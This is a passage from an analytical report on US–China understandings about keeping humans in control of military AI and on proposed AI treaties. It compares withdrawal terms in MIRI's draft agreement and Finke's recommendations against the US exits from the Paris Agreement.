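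His other doubt still stands. The channel may be a formal system with staff and procedures, or it may only mean that Bessent and He will call each other in a crisis. In that case, it could lapse when either man leaves office.

The two announcements also show a weakness of agreements made through parallel statements: there is no single signed text to settle disagreements over terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Xi was still saying "AI" in November. This disagreement is harmless, but a similar one over what counts as an incident would be a problem.

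The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

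China's account of the meeting is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention weapons or military decisions, or record Trump agreeing to anything on AI. Bessent may still be right, since China also took several days to confirm the incident channel, and Xi's general principle would cover military use. But nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

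### Whether the 2024 promise on human control survived

The November understanding resembles one Biden reached with Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary contained a similar statement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this the first such agreement between the two countries and said China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand.

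If the second statement continues the first, an informal promise has survived a change of president and party, which US membership in the Paris Agreement has twice failed to do. That would count against the view that legal form decides how long a commitment lasts.

The two statements differ, however, in scope and firmness. The 2024 text is fairly clear and covers only one decision, requiring human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends to military decisions in general, but he described its scope in different ways during the same interview. He first spoke of "any" military decisions, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

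These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets. The last version permits this because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version might forbid it because the drones make military decisions without a human involved in each one. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since someone who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision. For nuclear weapons, the older, narrower statement is still the stronger one.

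It is also unclear whether Trump's team meant to continue Biden's 2024 commitment. Bessent presented the understanding as an achievement of the trip, and the remarks Reuters quoted do not mention 2024. The most likely explanation for the resemblance is that both presidents wanted the same thing and could agree to it easily. Few presidents or generals want a machine to start a war on its own. The United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep humans in the loop on decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Biden gave up nothing in Lima.

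Human control of nuclear weapons has support from both parties, which the Paris Agreement never had, and faces no comparable opposition in Washington. Its survival shows that a commitment can last without legal force when both parties would follow it anyway. There is much less reason to expect the same of a commitment that requires sacrifices, such as a limit on how capable an AI model may be.

It is hard to verify whether either government has kept its word, because neither the 2024 statement nor the 2026 understanding, as Bessent described it, provided for inspections or reports. The United States could publicly uphold both while giving AI a larger role in advising commanders, and China would have no good way to know. With the Paris Agreement, other governments could at least check UN records to see whether the United States was a member.

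The understanding coexisted with a serious dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. One day after the agreement on military use was reached, Bessent insisted that competition between the countries would not affect it. His assurance is only mildly encouraging because it came so soon after the agreement.

The idea of human control has also had unusual personal support. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Xi was also in charge in 2024, so the idea has survived a change of leader only in the United States. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will inherit an understanding whose best-known wording comes from a television interview.

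## Proposed AI treaties: how they deal with a possible US reversal

Authors who write about AI treaties mention the Paris Agreement for different reasons. Only some have the US withdrawals in mind, and even fewer draw a conclusion from them about how long a US commitment on AI would last.

### Who cites the Paris exits, and what they infer

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* draws the most direct conclusion, that Trump is less likely to join AI treaties because he pulled out of Paris twice. It also gives a reason for doubt from his first term, when the United States, perhaps to counter Chinese influence, joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. The prediction has held up well for global agreements, which Trump has attacked, and less well for direct deals with China. But it concerns one president's attitude and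 doesn't address whether a later president would keep an earlier one's promises.

Josephine Schwab, who has written about the parallel for both AI safety and climate readers, argues that Paris failed partly because countries could leave without penalty. She wants AI agreements to penalize withdrawal, for example by tying market access to membership. Her model is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, which included trade measures against countries outside it and which no party has ever left. The threat of losing market access would work less well against the United States on AI, though, because other countries depend on American chips and models at least as much as American companies depend on foreign customers.

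Other works mention the exits more briefly. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that US withdrawals from climate accords, human rights systems and the World Health Organization have undermined the existing institutions of international governance. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate advocate, warns AI safety advocates against dismissing China, because climate campaigners long treated it as a wrecker and it is now filling the gap the United States left. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* paired the second Paris exit with the US refusal to sign the 2025 AI summit statement. Its headline called the statement a treaty, although it was only a political commitment.

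None of these papers claims that a Senate vote would have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. Elections also raise concerns outside the United States. In early 2025 the Canadian magazine Corporate Knights warned that Pierre Poilievre, then the opposition leader, might drop Canada's commitments on AI if he came to power.

Other papers use climate diplomacy as a model or a warning for AI without discussing withdrawal. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Palacio, 2026) praises the agreement's voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation. Borrowing from nuclear control, it would add independent testing, mandatory incident reporting and political bodies that can impose consequences. It appeared seven months after the second US exit took effect but does not mention the exit. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that governments needed 21 years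 of climate conferences to reach an agreement whose central emission cuts are not binding, and that AI will develop too fast for negotiations that long.

### Choosing a legal form

A president could not join an AI agreement with strict limits the way Obama joined Paris, because Obama's case for acting without Congress depended on the agreement requiring no change in US law. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban large training runs, put most AI chips under international monitoring and prohibit some research. Each party would have to punish researchers who broke the rules and pass new laws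 where necessary, so a US president would almost certainly need Congress.

One option is an Article II treaty. The best argument for it is that winning 67 senators requires support from both parties, which should make a later reversal less attractive. Nyarko's finding that such treaties last longer offers some support for this, subject to his study's caveats about cause and effect. But the UNFCCC had bipartisan support, and Trump is leaving it anyway. The process can also be very slow. The most recent example in *Treaties Don't Exist*, a short guide to the options for AI policy, is a tax treaty with Chile, which the two governments signed in 2010 and the United States ratified in 2023. The Senate may also never agree. Perlo blames the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, partly on negotiators who misjudged domestic support for ratifying it.

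A congressional-executive agreement needs fewer votes than an Article II treaty: a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 senators to overcome a filibuster. Congress could use the same bill to write the limits into domestic law. That law would still bind American companies after a president left the agreement, unless Congress had made it depend on the agreement. Congress passed no such law for the Paris Agreement. However, the president also enforces the law and could do so half-heartedly, and companies would press Congress to repeal it, arguing that foreign rivals no longer faced the same rules. Even so, this is probably the better form for an agreement that needs legislation anyway. The extra seven Senate votes for an Article II treaty would be useful evidence of support, but they would not remove the power to withdraw that presidents claim.

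AI safety researchers have argued online about whether MIRI should call for a "treaty" or an "international agreement". One participant recommended "international agreement", because national security experts take "treaty" to mean an Article II treaty and may think anyone who uses it loosely is ignorant. Another replied that international law uses "treaty" much more broadly, and that "agreement" suggests a president could impose an AI ban alone. He expected that companies would sue if a president did so, and that the Supreme Court would probably side with them. People familiar with MIRI's discussions said its advisers thought an "agreement" would be easier to win support for but also easier to withdraw from.

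MIRI has used both "agreement" and "treaty" for its proposals. Scher and colleagues call their draft an agreement, while the version published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The agreement would start with an executive council of the United States and China, and the treaty's council would have 15 members. But their withdrawal terms are almost identical, so the choice of word affects how people receive the proposal more than how easily a country could leave.

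### Starting small, or signing nothing

Governments could also start with executive arrangements and conclude the binding agreement later. Scher and colleagues outline a plan that starts with a joint US–Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then share information, track chips and develop ways to verify limits. Arms control has often developed in similar stages. Federal agencies can also cooperate directly with their foreign counterparts, as the AI safety institutes do. Manheim, in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, adds that governments can start negotiating before they settle the technical terms.

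Such arrangements can be made quickly, but a new president can drop them just as quickly. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that the US government sees cooperation between AI institutes as a basis for serious agreements, since it nearly closed its own institute by accident. The institute has survived, but its work with foreign partners has not led to limits on AI. MIRI does not favor the gradual approach either. Scher and colleagues present their staged path as a hypothetical scenario, and the book's version advises against smaller first steps because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

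In *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the free-market think tank R Street Institute supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes any enforceable limit. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage, and when Japan withdrew in 1934, the other powers had spent years building their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge program. The institute argues that cheating is even easier with AI, because inspectors have nothing like tonnage to measure and cannot tell a compliant research program from one that breaks the rules.

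R Street is right that a country can lose by keeping a promise that its rival breaks, but its claim that nothing is measurable is too strong. MIRI's draft limits the computing used to train a model, and training a frontier model requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find these chips through supply-chain records, power use, inspections and spying. But they also estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years of unrestricted research, a developer could do the same work with one twenty-seventh of the computing. The draft therefore restricts research too, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect than a data center.

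### How hard it should be to leave

R Street worries mainly that China would cheat, but a Chinese official might worry more that the United States would leave, as it left the Paris Agreement. MIRI's draft and a 2026 paper by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, both include terms for withdrawal, but those terms are nearly opposite.

| | Paris Agreement | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation |
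|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Reason needed to leave | None | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardize the country's supreme interests | "Extraordinary events" |
| Notice | One year, after an initial three-year bar | 12 months | Four months |
| Duties on leaving | None | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None specified |

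Under MIRI's draft, a country that gives notice of withdrawal must spend the next 12 months helping inspectors confirm that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence after leaving, it can still face what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers.

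This is an extreme form of the penalty for leaving that Schwab finds missing from Paris. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, and that penalties can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Penalizing the United States would be harder still. A president who left in order to build more powerful AI would want to keep the chips, and the other parties would then have to accept this or attack a nuclear power. The requirement for extraordinary events would not restrain the president much, because each country decides for itself whether they have occurred. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had the same wording.

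Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. Either would give the other parties power over a country that had already left, without using force. But terms this severe might keep the United States from joining, since senators would be giving a rival the ability to shut down American data centers.

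Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes that problem more seriously. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training computation. The cap has no technical means of enforcement, so countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would be more likely to break the agreement if it left them too little freedom.

Finke surveyed nine earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including Paris. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before then. Finke covers both US exits from Paris but draws no lesson from them about Senate approval. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the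 agreement by two years or end it.

A fixed term makes the commitment more modest and perhaps easier to accept. But any five-year agreement would run through at least one US presidential election, and a president who disliked it could simply refuse to renew it, which would not count as a withdrawal.

Finke bases his notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins building a data center for them. The members need time to leave and stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, but the fastest frontier facility so far took about four. He therefore recommends four months, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements. He assumes that construction does not get faster and that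 members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

His four months are meant to protect the country that leaves, while MIRI's 12 months are meant to protect everyone else. MIRI's purpose is more relevant to a US reversal, because the United States is the leading AI power and its partners would need time to respond. Neither exit clause specifies who in Washington must approve a withdrawal, so both leave the decision to whatever power the president can claim under US law.

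### What can change during a notice period

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow roughly tenfold during a 12-month notice period and slightly more than double during a four-month one. If the best models had a time horizon of 20 hours on the day a country gave notice, it would reach about 200 hours after 12 months, compared with 43 hours after four.

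This calculation assumes unrestricted development, which an effective agreement would prevent. A country remains bound until its notice period ends, so its progress should be much slower. The calculation applies better to developers outside the agreement, or to a government that considers itself free as soon as it gives notice, as Trump did with Paris in 2025. If a government does this, a longer notice period would give the other members more warning but would not restrain the departing country.

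Rejoining an AI agreement would undo less of the damage than rejoining Paris did. The first US absence from Paris lasted 107 days, and emissions in that time made little difference to the total already in the atmosphere. At METR's rate, the same absence from an AI agreement would allow almost a full doubling. A returning government could stop new training runs and put its chips back under inspection. But its researchers would still know any methods they had discovered, and inspectors could not easily prove that nobody had kept a copy of a trained model. Scher and colleagues note that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Other countries might also have left the agreement in the meantime to keep up.

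### Whether partners would still cooperate

Past exits may also make other governments less willing to sign any agreement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the first absence from Paris was enough to "tarnish U.S. credibility on the world stage". In Harvard EELP's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026), Biniaz and the law professor Jody Freeman discuss what the later exits mean for that credibility and the need for bipartisan support if climate policy is to last. Neither source measures how much less other governments cooperated as a result.

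China agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with the United States within months of the second Paris exit, so a record of withdrawal does not rule out cooperation. But those arrangements required very little of China, which would need far more confidence in Washington to open its data centers to inspectors or give up chips. A damaged reputation could also weaken an agreement after it took effect. In Finke's scenario, countries comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a government that others already expect to leave has less reputation to lose by leaving.

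Palacio proposes testing and verification as a response to weak trust. These can reveal secret violations, but they don't address a president's open withdrawal by formal notice. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that breaches a chosen treaty. This might reassure other countries while the treaty was in force, but an agent would presumably stop refusing such instructions once its government had lawfully left, unless its designers had planned for withdrawal.
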